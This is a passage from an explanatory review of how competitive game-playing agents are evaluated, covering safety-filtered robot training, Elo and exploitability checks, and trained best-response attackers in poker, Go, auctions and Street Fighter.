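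| Early termination + filter | 51.3 ± 5.5 | 87.6 ± 3.6 | 46.0 ± 3.4 | 69.1 ± 7.6 |
| Reward penalty + filter | 53.5 ± 7.8 | 89.2 ± 5.2 | 41.6 ± 2.4 | 76.6 ± 3.0 |
| CPO + filter | 40.5 ± 8.6 | 84.3 ± 7.6 | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 71.4 ± 4.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian + filter | 44.6 ± 7.9 | 91.5 ± 2.2 | 49.5 ± 5.0 | 75.7 ± 5.4 |

For the symmetric game, Wu and colleagues also report Elo ratings and pool exploitability. S2C has the highest rating, 139, followed by the reward penalty with a filter at 37. S2C's pool exploitability is 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the other eight methods.

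Luck in individual matches hardly affects the win rates, because a method's win rate over 31,200 games has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.3 percentage points. Differences between training runs affect them far more. In the symmetric game, S2C leads early termination by 20.5 percentage points, and the spread between seeds gives this difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. In the asymmetric game, the lead is 9.4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, because early termination's results vary widely from seed to seed. Five seeds are too few to establish that S2C wins more often than early termination in that game, though S2C is clearly safer.

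S2C is also more consistent. In the symmetric game, its win rate has a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds, compared with 5.5 to 11.4 for the other methods. Someone who can train only once would value this almost as much as the higher average.

A collision counts as a violation by both robots, so a robot can win a game because its opponent caused a collision and still have that game counted against its safe rate. Some of S2C's unsafe games may be of this kind, but the paper doesn't report falls, exits and collisions separately.

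The authors also don't make clear how they chose the agents for the tournament. They say they selected the saved versions with the best self-play payoff, but in a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's average payoff against an exact copy of itself is zero, however well it plays. They presumably used matches between different saved versions, or a payoff that included other rewards.

### Adding the filter afterwards

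S2C might have won only because its filter prevented falls and collisions. The filtered baselines test this because they use the same filter but trained without it. The table shows how many percentage points each baseline gained or lost when Wu and colleagues added the filter.

| Baseline | Safe rate, symmetric | Win rate, symmetric | Safe rate, asymmetric | Win rate, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
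| Early termination | +3.4 | −4.7 | −0.6 | −22.1 |
| Reward penalty | +13.3 | +0.7 | +7.7 | −9.8 |
| CPO | +19.0 | +2.9 | +24.5 | +8.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +22.4 | +7.4 | +8.1 | −13.5 |

In the symmetric game, the filter raised every baseline's safe rate, by up to 22.4 points, but changed no win rate by more than 7.4 points. Three of the four filtered baselines had safe rates above S2C's or within about three points of it, but all of them won far fewer games than S2C.

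Win rates rose less than the number of avoided violations might suggest. If the PPO-Lagrangian robots had won half of the games in which the filter prevented a violation, their win rate would have risen by about 11 points instead of 7.4. For CPO, the same calculation gives 9.5 points, and the actual gain was 2.9. Either the robots usually lost the games that the filter allowed them to finish, or the filter also kept them from winning games that they would otherwise have won.

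Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the baselines never learned to work with the filter, so in some situations they keep proposing unsafe actions, the filter keeps overriding them, and they play badly. The paper doesn't report how often the filter intervened, so it doesn't test this explanation directly. The asymmetric results do support it, because the filter lowered three of the four win rates there, in one case by 22.1 points. That is hard to explain unless the filter was disrupting tactics that had worked without it.

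Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested the same idea without an opponent in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained simulated drones to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum possible return of 250. Drones trained normally averaged 222 without a filter and 200 with one. Penalizing violations during training reduced this drop, and the best drones trained this way earned 210 with the filter. Drones trained with the filter and a small penalty for each correction earned 214.

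The direction of the difference fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, but 214 is only slightly better than 210. A small loss of speed or smoothness may matter more in a race, where it can decide who wins, but the drone results don't show that it would make a robot 20 or 30 percentage points worse. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also started training episodes only from safe positions, so the filter wasn't the only difference between the two kinds of training.

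They also found that drones can come to depend on the filter. When they removed it, the drones that had earned 214 earned only 31. Drones trained with a correction penalty ten times as large kept their average return of about 211, although they still violated the constraints. S2C has no correction penalty, and the tournament didn't test S2C robots without their filter. If the filter failed on a real robot, S2C might therefore do much worse than a method that never had one.

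Policies seem to adapt when they train with a filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) trained a controller for a drifting car, and the filter made large corrections early in training but intervened less later.

S2C may also have an advantage because a robot that trains with a filter spends less time falling over and more time practising the race. Wu and colleagues observed that feints and stop-and-turn manoeuvres appeared noticeably earlier in S2C's training than in the baselines'. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car needed fewer steps to learn to circle quickly when a filter kept it off the walls. One could separate the two causes by giving finished baselines a short period of extra training with the filter. If they caught up quickly, they had mainly lacked practice with the filter, but if they stayed behind, S2C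 had probably learned better tactics.

### Checking the Elo ratings

The calculations below use the published results but are not from the paper. S2C's rating is 102 points higher than the runner-up's, which implies an average score of about 0.64 in matches between them. This looks low for a method that won 76.5% of its games against the pool, even considering that the runner-up is one of the stronger opponents.

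The order below first place is also odd. The filtered reward penalty has the second-highest rating, although it won 53.5% of its games and early termination won 56.0%. All nine methods played the same number of games against each other, so a maximum-likelihood fit must rank them by win rate, which would put early termination second.

Because the schedule is equal, the published win rates are enough to calculate such a fit. With the average rating set to zero, S2C gets about 185 points, early termination 38 and the filtered reward penalty 21. S2C's lead of about 160 points over the filtered reward penalty predicts a score of about 0.72 against it. The published ratings differ from this fit in both their order and the size of S2C's lead.

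Wu and colleagues say they computed the ratings "jointly based on all matches", with a scale factor of 400 and bootstrap confidence intervals. A bootstrap repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the games to see how much the result varies. "Jointly" suggests a single fit to all the results, but they don't name the procedure. The bootstrap doesn't rule out ratings updated game by game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for such ratings because they depend on the order of the games.

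Game-by-game updating could explain both discrepancies. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) points out that Elo updates have a fixed step size. The ratings therefore keep fluctuating around the fitted values. For a player with fixed opponents, the standard deviation of these fluctuations is approximately the square root of 87K, or about 53 points when K is 32 and 37 points when K is 16. Early termination and the filtered reward penalty are only 17 points apart in the fit, so they could easily change places.

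The effect would be stronger if the program processed one pairing at a time. When K is 32, a game has only about 1% of its original influence on a rating after another hundred games. Each pairing had 3,900 games, so a method's final rating would depend almost entirely on its last opponent. Shuffling the games and averaging the ratings over many resamples would remove most of these problems, so this explanation also requires that the authors didn't do that.

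Alternatively, they may have rated the 45 agents separately and then averaged the ratings for each method. The order of methods by average rating can differ slightly from their order by average win rate. But separate ratings would tend to increase S2C's lead, since treating strong and weak seeds as a single player blurs the differences between methods. A different set of games or a mislabelled bar in the chart could also be responsible.

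Draws are an unlikely cause. The nine win rates average exactly 50%, so any draws must already be split between the two sides. A fit that models draws explicitly, like the one in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), wouldn't change the order either, because it also gives each player half a win for a draw.

The disputed second place matters little in practice. The two win rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 between seeds, so the tournament can't show which method is better. S2C comes first by either measure. But until the authors publish their procedure, the 102-point lead is a poor basis for predicting how often S2C would beat the runner-up, and the win rates are better evidence.

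### Checking the exploitability figure

Wu and colleagues calculated pool exploitability separately for each of the five S2C agents and then averaged the results. The average, 0.11, means that an S2C agent's strongest opponent beat it in about 55.5% of games on average. For the other methods, the strongest opponents won between 77% and 87.5% of games.

Nobody trained an attacker against the finished agents, although researchers have done this for a fighting game. The maximum covers only opponents that had prepared for other rivals, so one trained specifically to beat a finished agent could do much better. Wu and colleagues already had a suitable training algorithm, so they could have frozen an S2C agent along with its filter and trained a new robot to beat it.

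Chance, however, may have inflated the figure. With five seeds per method, each pair of methods has 25 pairs of agents, so each pair of agents played 156 games. When two agents are evenly matched, their measured net win rate has a standard error of 0.08. Suppose an S2C agent is exactly as good as four of its opponents and clearly better than the rest. Its true pool exploitability is 0, but the highest of the four measured rates will be about 0.08 on average. With ten equal opponents it will be about 0.12. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this bias, because taking the maximum pushes every seed's figure upwards. The published 0.11 is therefore compatible with a pool in which no agent is better than S2C.

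The paper doesn't specify whether a seed's "strongest evaluated opponent" is a single agent or all five agents of one method together. If it is all five, each rate is based on 780 games, the standard error is about 0.04, and the bias is smaller.

It also matters whether S2C agents from different seeds played each other. Wu and colleagues say the pool contains agents from all nine methods, which would include S2C. But the 31,200 games in each row of their results cover only the eight other methods, and they don't mention matches between seeds of one method. If S2C agents played each other, those evenly matched games would be enough to explain a figure near 0.11. Otherwise, S2C was the only method that didn't have to face S2C agents.

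The other methods did have to play S2C's agents. S2C's average win rate of 76.5% corresponds to a net win rate of 0.53, so its agents were probably the strongest opponents for most or all of the baselines. The baselines' range of 0.54 to 0.75 would then largely measure how badly they lose to S2C, which the win rates already show. These figures are still good evidence that the baselines have serious weaknesses, since chance can't account for values so high. S2C's low figure is less informative, because the best agent in a pool faces no stronger opponent that could reveal its weaknesses.

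Wu and colleagues argue that because the pool includes baselines without a filter, S2C is hard to exploit even for opponents that make no commitment to safe play. But these baselines were reckless by accident, since their training discouraged violations, and they never had the chance to learn which dangerous moves work against S2C. An opponent that deliberately provoked collisions that were blamed on S2C would be a harder test.

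### Matches against a human

Wu and colleagues ran S2C and the four unfiltered baselines on a real Unitree Go2 against a human opponent, who can look for weaknesses in a way that a fixed pool can't. Each method played the asymmetric game ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. Trackers on the robot and the person reported their positions, and the robot's onboard computer chose an action 50 times a second. The robot succeeded as attacker if it reached the line and as defender if it held the human off until time ran out.

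With only ten trials, the success rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals in the table are exact binomial intervals calculated from the published percentages.

| Method and role | Successes out of 10 | 95% interval for success rate | Safe trials out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, attacking | 7 | 35–93% | 8 |
| Early termination, attacking | 5 | 19–81% | 6 |
| Reward penalty, attacking | 3 | 7–65% | 3 |
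| CPO, attacking | 0 | 0–31% | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, attacking | 2 | 3–56% | 2 |
| S2C, defending | 7 | 35–93% | 9 |
| Early termination, defending | 6 | 26–88% | 8 |
| Reward penalty, defending | 4 | 12–74% | 5 |
| CPO, defending | 0 | 0–31% | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, defending | 1 | 0–45% | 6 |

Across both roles, S2C succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and early termination in 11. A difference at least this large would occur about half the time if the two were equally good. S2C's lead over the reward penalty, which succeeded 7 times, is borderline (p ≈ 0.06). Only CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with 0 and 3 successes, are clearly worse than S2C. The trials show that S2C can play on a real robot against a person, but not that it is better than early termination. They also don't include the filtered baselines, so they can't show whether training with the filter matters on the robot.

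CPO's results show that a safe rate can be misleading without a measure of success. As a defender, CPO committed no violations but never stopped the human. Wu and colleagues report that it crossed the field passively and didn't contest the human's path. It committed a violation in every trial as an attacker.

The causes of failure also differed. The attacking reward-penalty and PPO-Lagrangian robots had as many safe trials as successes, so all their failures apparently involved a violation. S2C failed in six of its 20 trials, and three of those failures involved no violation. In one, it didn't reach the line, and in the other two, the human got past it.

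Wu and colleagues also measured how fast the human moved, as a sign of how demanding each opponent was. The human's average peak speed was highest against S2C, at 2.14 metres per second when the robot attacked and 2.40 when it defended. It was 1.86 and 2.07 against early termination, and 0.74 and 1.10 against PPO-Lagrangian. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that S2C faced the hardest challenge. But the human's speed also depends on how the robot plays, since the human has little reason to run if the robot falls over early and may have to sprint if it defends well. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the human knew which method was controlling the robot, or in what order the methods played. Both could affect the results, because a person may try harder against a favoured method and will probably learn from earlier rounds.

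## Poker and other card games: computing the worst opponent

Nobody trained an attacker against the finished touchdown robots, so their pool exploitability does not identify their worst opponent. In small card and board games, a computer can calculate the worst opponent exactly. Researchers can also use these games to test methods for larger ones, where they have to search for a strong attacker without knowing how much stronger the worst opponent would be.

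### Working backwards from the end of the game

Because the victim's policy is frozen, a program that computes a best response can treat the victim's moves as random events with known probabilities. The program starts with the attacker's last decisions, finds the action that wins the most on average at each one, and records those winnings. It then uses them to choose the best action at each preceding decision, and repeats this step until it reaches the start of the game.

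The attacker can't see the victim's hand, so it must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it. Such a group of situations is called an information state.

In a poker game with a single bet, each player starts by putting one chip in the pot. The victim receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and the attacker always holds a middle card. The victim can check, in which case the better card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If the victim bets, the attacker can fold and lose its first chip, or call by adding a second chip, in which case the better card wins. Suppose the victim always bets with the high card and bets with the low card half the time.

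The attacker makes one decision, after the victim bets. In half of all games the victim holds the high card and bets, and in a quarter it holds the low card and bets. The table shows these probabilities multiplied by the chips the attacker wins or loses.

| Victim's card after a bet | Probability | Attacker folds | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Low | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
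| Total | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

The attacker would do best to fold against the high card and call against the low one, but it can't tell which card the victim holds. It must therefore choose one action for both cases, and calling gives the better total. In the remaining quarter of games, the victim checks with its low card and the attacker wins one chip, which adds 0.25 to the attacker's average. The best response therefore loses an average of 0.25 chips per game to the victim.

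With perfect play, the victim would earn a third of a chip. It would bet with a low card only a third of the time, which makes calling and folding equally good for the attacker. The victim being tested earns 1/4 of a chip against its worst opponent, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4, or about 0.083. A program that let the attacker choose separately for each card the victim might hold would give 0.58, seven times the correct value.

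The best response to an agent can win much more against it than a perfect opponent does. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. A nearly perfect opponent won an average of 0.72 per game against it, while the best response won about 2.39. A perfect opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which guards against losses but doesn't target a particular agent's mistakes. Testing an agent against a pool of opponents can therefore miss most of its exploitability, even if the pool includes a perfect player.

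### Exact figures for five larger games

For years, researchers tested new learning methods on Leduc hold'em, which has only 936 information states, because few programs could compute exact exploitability for anything much larger. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computes it for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is liar's dice, in which players bid on the dice both have secretly rolled. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting two edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

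The full game trees have up to 29 billion positions. Rudolph and colleagues use a representation about a thousand times more compact, which lists each player's possible sequences of observations and actions. Their program calculates how much the attacker earns from each sequence against the frozen victim, much like the totals in the table above, then chooses the attacker's actions by working backwards from the end of the game. This takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware. The general-purpose routine in OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games.

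They used the program to settle a dispute about how to train agents for games with hidden information. An agent that simply plays against itself can go round in circles, as when it learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. Researchers therefore adapted methods that provably approach an equilibrium when a computer can carry them out exactly:

- Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. NFSP is a version for neural networks.
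- Double oracle also trains best responses, but against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier policies. PSRO is its neural version.
- Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps track, at each information state, of how much better each action would have done, and shifts towards the actions it regrets not having taken. ESCHER is a neural version.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that generic policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards, would do at least as well if tuned properly. They tested PPO, the algorithm used to train the touchdown robots, along with a variant, PPG, and a closely related method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). A seventh method, R-NaD, is a less standard policy gradient method designed for such games.

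Each of the seven methods was tested with 50 randomly chosen configurations in each game and three seeds per configuration, for 5,250 training runs. The best five configurations for each method and game were then run with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs for a total of 7,000. Every run lasted 10 million steps. Choosing configurations on one set of runs and reporting results from another prevents a lucky seed from inflating a method's reported results.

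The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO occasionally found an equilibrium in Dark Hex but mostly did badly. The table gives PSRO's exploitability in the tuning runs for the four board games, where 1 means the worst opponent wins every game. A tenth of its configurations had exploitability at or below the figure in the fourth column.

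| Game | Information states (millions) | Value to the first player | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 23.3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Dark Hex, abrupt | 27.3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The exploitability figures average over both seats, so the first player's advantage cancels out. For comparison, when Rudolph and colleagues checked their code against earlier results, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex.

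Policy gradient methods may have looked weak before because they were poorly tuned. These methods usually include a bonus for keeping the policy random, and the best values for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Such low values suit tasks without an opponent, but in games with hidden information, an opponent can easily beat a predictable agent.

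Rudolph and colleagues tuned the specialised methods themselves, although they had predicted that these methods would lose. They acknowledge this problem and include all the runs in the paper. They tested only one method from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, and four of the five games are very similar. Longer training might change the methods' ranking, since early experiments suggested that all of them were still improving after 10 million steps.

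In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) repeated the comparison on company takeovers. Two bidders receive noisy estimates of a company's value and submit sealed bids, and each bidder's score is its own profit minus the other's. In the main test, PPG reached an exploitability of 0.013 and PPO 0.016, against 0.122 for a neural version of CFR and 0.496 for NFSP. Only the policy gradient methods had their learning rates tuned, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Exact CFR, which stores every information state separately, reached a lower exploitability than any of them, 0.0037, and took 69 seconds, while PPO and PPG each took about 300. The case for policy gradient methods is therefore strongest in games too large for an exact solver, but nobody can compute exact exploitability in those games either.

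### Looking one action ahead

Computing an exact best response is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Without betting limits, the game has around 10^160 decision points. Poker researchers then turned to local best response, which *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes as a way to find a lower bound on exploitability with little computation.

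The method tracks how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand. All hands start equally likely, and after each of the victim's actions the method updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, using the victim's known policy. In the one-bet game above, the victim bets with every high card and half of its low cards, so after a bet the high card has a probability of 2/3. The attacker then estimates what each of its actions would earn if both players only checked or called from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

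In the one-bet game, this gives the exact best response, because no betting follows a call. In real poker, more betting usually follows, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Local best response found 99% of the exact exploitability of a limit hold'em player who always calls, for whom its assumption is correct, but only 65% for one who acts at random.

Unlike a true best response, which can ignore options that don't help, local best response can do worse when it gets more options, because its faulty estimate may make a bad one look good. Timbers and colleagues point to a case in which local best response went from losing 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to winning 46 thousandths against the same policy when researchers changed the bet sizes it could use.

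A poor result for the attacker is therefore hard to interpret. OpenHoldem reports a test of its own learned poker agent in which local best response lost about 336 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 40,000 hands. The paper grants that this doesn't prove the agent is flawless but treats it as evidence of low exploitability. The evidence is very weak, because an equilibrium player would at least break even against any agent when the two take turns in each seat, so an attacker that loses has done worse than an opponent that is certain to exist.

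### Searching further ahead

Timbers and colleagues replaced the single step and the check-or-call assumption with a deeper search and a neural network that learns from experience. They call the algorithm ISMCTS-BR. It trains an attacker against one frozen policy and chooses each of the attacker's actions in five steps:

1. It calculates the exact probability of each hidden situation, such as each hand the victim might hold, from the victim's policy and the moves so far.
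2. It draws one of these situations at random and plays the game forward in simulation. On the victim's turns, it uses the frozen policy. On the attacker's turns, it favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
3. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in its records, it stops and uses the network's estimate of the result. If the game has ended, it uses the actual result.
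4. It adds the result to its records, which hold one entry per information state. All situations that look the same to the attacker share an entry, so the attacker can't make use of cards it hasn't seen.
5. After many simulations, it chooses an action according to how often it tried each one.

Training then moves the network's estimates towards the actual results of games and its recommendations towards the choices the search made. Better estimates lead to better searches, which give the network better examples to learn from.

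The search needs access to the victim's policy, which a real opponent may not have. It can use an imitation of the policy instead, but the resulting attacker is weaker. The algorithm must also list every hidden situation the victim might be in, which is possible for a two-card poker hand but not for games with vast amounts of hidden information.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker, ISMCTS-BR, on policies whose exact exploitability they knew. They stopped CFR+, a fast variant of CFR, after ten rounds, so its policies were sensible but still had weaknesses. In seven small games, ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. Against random play in limit hold'em, it found 90%, compared with 65% for local best response. However, it can be much slower than exact computation in small games. In an earlier version of the paper, an exact best response in Leduc hold'em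 took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds, five million times as long.

The attacker's training curve also shows how hard a policy is to exploit. In Leduc hold'em, a policy that always folds and a CFR+ policy after seven iterations have almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the CFR+ policy was harder for the attacker to exploit.

Timbers and colleagues tested their method, ISMCTS-BR, against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, a no-limit hold'em program that won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. ISMCTS-BR won 1.259 big blinds per hand, more than the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand.

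Local best response had already done much better against the original program. It won 522 or 763, depending on the allowed bets, when it could bet from the start, but up to 4,020 when researchers made it check or call in the first two rounds. The restriction probably helped because local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is least realistic early in a hand. Timbers and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the unrestricted versions, and their method needs less poker knowledge. But only the highest figure matters as a lower bound on exploitability. If the reconstruction is accurate, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third as much as the simpler local best response.

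### Attacking AlphaZero agents

Exploitability and Elo ratings seem to rank two Go agents differently. Timbers and colleagues trained both agents with AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with tree search. One learned to evaluate positions by predicting the final result, as in the original AlphaZero, and the other by predicting its own evaluation 25 moves later. The first agent won 23.25% of its games against the second, which puts it 207 Elo points lower. But the attacker, ISMCTS-BR, won about 20% of its games against the lower-rated agent and about 40% against the higher-rated one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the lower-rated agent was less exploitable.

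These figures can't establish that. A copy of either agent would win half of its games against the original if they alternated colours, so an attacker that wins 20% or 40% does worse than the copy would. The figures do suggest that the higher-rated agent was easier for this attacker to learn to beat with the same amount of training.

An attacker that almost always loses has few successes to learn from. Timbers and colleagues therefore trained theirs against weakened versions of AlphaZero, which normally ran 800 simulations before each move. The attacker first faced a version that ran only one, then versions that ran 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. After training, the attacker won around 90% of its games, a net payoff of 0.8. Earlier attackers had exposed almost none of this weakness.

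The earlier version of the paper reports that the attacker could exploit a chess-playing AlphaZero agent after 50,000 rounds of the agent's training but not after 100,000 or more. Better opponents almost certainly existed, because the agent could beat level 5 of the chess program Stockfish but no higher level. Timbers and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to a lack of early wins, since it started with a randomly initialised network and never found a winning line.

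The earlier version also describes an attacker that beat AlphaZero at Go by playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero expected to win and passed, which ended the game, but the scoring program gave the win to the attacker. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones first and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, but most Go software doesn't do this. AlphaZero misjudged these positions because it had rarely seen such full boards in unfinished games. The weakness was real under the rules it had trained with, though an owner who cares only about games against people might still ignore it.

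### How much an attacker misses

As in Go, a learned attacker can win far less than the worst possible opponent would, and its own results don't show how much less. The only direct way to measure the gap is to run the attacker against policies whose exploitability is already known.

Policies with known exploitability are easy to make in a solved game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy 90% of the time and chooses rock the other 10% has an exploitability of exactly 0.1. An attacker that earns only 0.08 against this player has missed a fifth of the possible gain. Naboulsi made similar policies for the takeover auction by mixing an equilibrium policy with random bids in different proportions. For each mixture, he computed the exact exploitability and then trained PPO attackers with five different seeds. He did this in a standard auction, where each bidder has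 one estimate of the company's value, and in a larger one, where each bidder has three.

| Estimates per bidder | Exact exploitability | Found by the attacker | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.900 | 0.903 | 100% |
| One | 0.043 | 0.039 | 91% |
| One | 0.020 | 0.011 | 55% |
| One | 0.0037 | 0.001 | 27% |
| Three | 0.966 | 0.942 | 98% |
| Three | 0.184 | 0.157 | 85% |
| Three | 0.050 | 0.028 | 56% |
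| Three | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0% |

The attacker finds almost all of a large weakness but only part of a small one. Naboulsi considers it reliable down to an exploitability of about 0.04 with one estimate per bidder and about 0.10 with three. The figure of 0.903 exceeds the exact value by chance, as each measurement uses 20,000 games and has a standard error of about 0.01. Keeping the best of many attackers biases the score upward, but a researcher can remove this bias by playing fresh games with the chosen attacker and reporting that score. Timbers and colleagues average over the last five versions of the network to avoid picking a lucky moment in training.

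Naboulsi then used the attacker on the auction with eight estimates per bidder, which has about 6 × 10^14 possible histories, too many for exact calculation. The attacker earned 0.999 against random bids and 0.071 against a simple bidder who always offers what the company seems to be worth. It found no profitable attack against the policies trained with PPO and PPG, which Naboulsi takes to mean that their exploitability is below about 0.04.

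That is too optimistic, because the limit of reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.10 when the number of estimates increased from one to three, and its value for eight is unknown. Naboulsi acknowledges that the result relies on extrapolation and doesn't certify an equilibrium. He also doubled the attacker's training and enlarged its network. This didn't change the results against random bids and the simple bidder, but neither is a hard opponent.

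The test policies are another limitation. A policy that bids at random is weak in every situation in the game, so an attacker encounters the weakness constantly. A trained agent may play well almost everywhere and badly in a few situations that rarely arise, like AlphaZero on a nearly full board. An attacker that succeeds against random bidding can still miss these rare weaknesses.

No program can compute exact values for Go, full no-limit poker or the touchdown game, so researchers can't use them to calibrate an attacker. They can instead test the attacker on a smaller version of the game, or on opponents so weak that the best response is obvious. Timbers and colleagues did the latter in Go. They assumed that a perfect attacker would win every game against an opponent that moves at random, and ISMCTS-BR won every game. The same algorithm later won only 20% to 40% of its games against AlphaZero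 until it got the easier practice opponents.

When calibration is impossible, it is better to run several different attackers than one and report the largest result, which is the best available lower bound on exploitability. Against Slumbot, this would have meant reporting 4,020 instead of 1,259. The attackers should use different search methods, because several seeds of one algorithm may all get stuck in the same way.

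An upper bound on exploitability requires a proof, however many attackers an agent has been tested against. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) give one for populations in which each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others. They prove that their planning method produces an approximate equilibrium whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error. The proof assumes that the agents and their surroundings behave smoothly enough. It also depends on a single agent having little effect on a large population, so it does not help with a race between two robots.

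## Street Fighter: the same agents measured both ways

Li and colleagues used both Elo ratings and trained attackers to measure one set of agents that play *Street Fighter II*, one of the games in the FightLadder collection. The highest-rated agent on the left side of the screen had an Elo rating of 1682, but an attacker trained against it won 94% of their games.

### The game and its reward

Two fighters punch, kick and block until one runs out of health or time expires. Both players control the same character, Ryu, so neither has better moves. Every eight frames, or seven to eight times a second, an agent receives recent images of the screen and chooses one of eight movements and one of six attacks. It can also perform a special move, such as a fireball, as a single action, whereas a person must press a sequence of buttons. Separate agents play the left and right sides.

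Li and colleagues found that their methods couldn't learn well from wins and losses alone, so the training reward also counts damage. By default, damage dealt has three times the weight of damage taken. If both fighters lose 10 points of health in an exchange, each gains 30 for damage dealt and loses 10 for damage taken, for a net reward of 20 before scaling. The training game is therefore not zero-sum, although the matches that decide the ratings are. Agents may learn to trade blows because both are rewarded for it, and a patient opponent could exploit this habit.

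### Five ways to train the agents

All five methods use PPO and start from a policy trained against the hardest built-in computer opponent. In independent learning, which the touchdown robots also used, the left and right agents learn at the same time. Two-timescale learning does the same, except that one agent learns in much smaller steps, which guarantees convergence to an equilibrium under some assumptions. Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against all earlier opponents, chosen with equal probability.

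Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose among the earlier opponents more carefully. The method plays the saved left policies against the saved right ones, calculates an equilibrium mixture from the results, and trains a new policy to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the population adds scissors next. Once the population has all three, the equilibrium mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it.

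League training, which comes from work on the strategy game StarCraft II, trains attackers alongside the main agents. Each side has a main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main exploiter trains to beat the opposing main agent, while the league exploiters train against saved versions of all opposing agents. The main agent practises against current and saved opponents, including exploiters, so it can learn to defend against attacks that have worked before.

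### Ratings and attack results

Li and colleagues built the rating pool from each method's ten best agents, five for each side, and the built-in computer opponents. They then froze each method's highest-rated agent on each side and trained a PPO attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The table shows each method's best rating and the attacker's win rate over three seeds. The pretrained policy was trained only against the computer opponents.

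| Method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Elo, left | Attacker's wins against left agent | Elo, right | Attacker's wins against right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 | 94 ± 5% | 1503 | 94 ± 0% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 | 97 ± 2% | 1517 | 88 ± 5% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 | 96 ± 3% | 1164 | 91 ± 3% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 | 96 ± 2% | 919 | 90 ± 5% |
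| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 | 100 ± 0% | 1150 | 95 ± 1% |
| Pretrained policy | – | – | 99 ± 2% | – | 99 ± 1% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 | – | 1541 | – |

The Elo ratings differ widely between the methods. Against an opponent rated 1082, the Elo formula predicts that the left-side agent from independent learning will score 50% and the one from league training 97%. Yet attackers trained against these two agents won nearly the same share of games, 96% and 94% respectively. League training also used about 14 times as many steps as independent learning. Li and colleagues report that the ratings from independent learning had stopped rising, so the extra steps alone may not explain the rating gap.

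The ratings poorly predict how the agents rank against attackers. Three left-side agents have ratings within three points of each other, too close to rank. In the other 17 pairs of agents on the same side, the higher-rated agent lost less often to its attacker in 11 and more often in 6, while guessing would be right in about half.

Most of the differences in attack results are also too small to trust. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, the two-point difference between league training and independent learning on the left has a standard error of more than three points. On the right, the win rate of PSRO's attacker was six points lower than that of league training's, with a standard error of about three points. With so few seeds, that is weak evidence. If the ± figures are standard errors, the evidence for both differences is even weaker.

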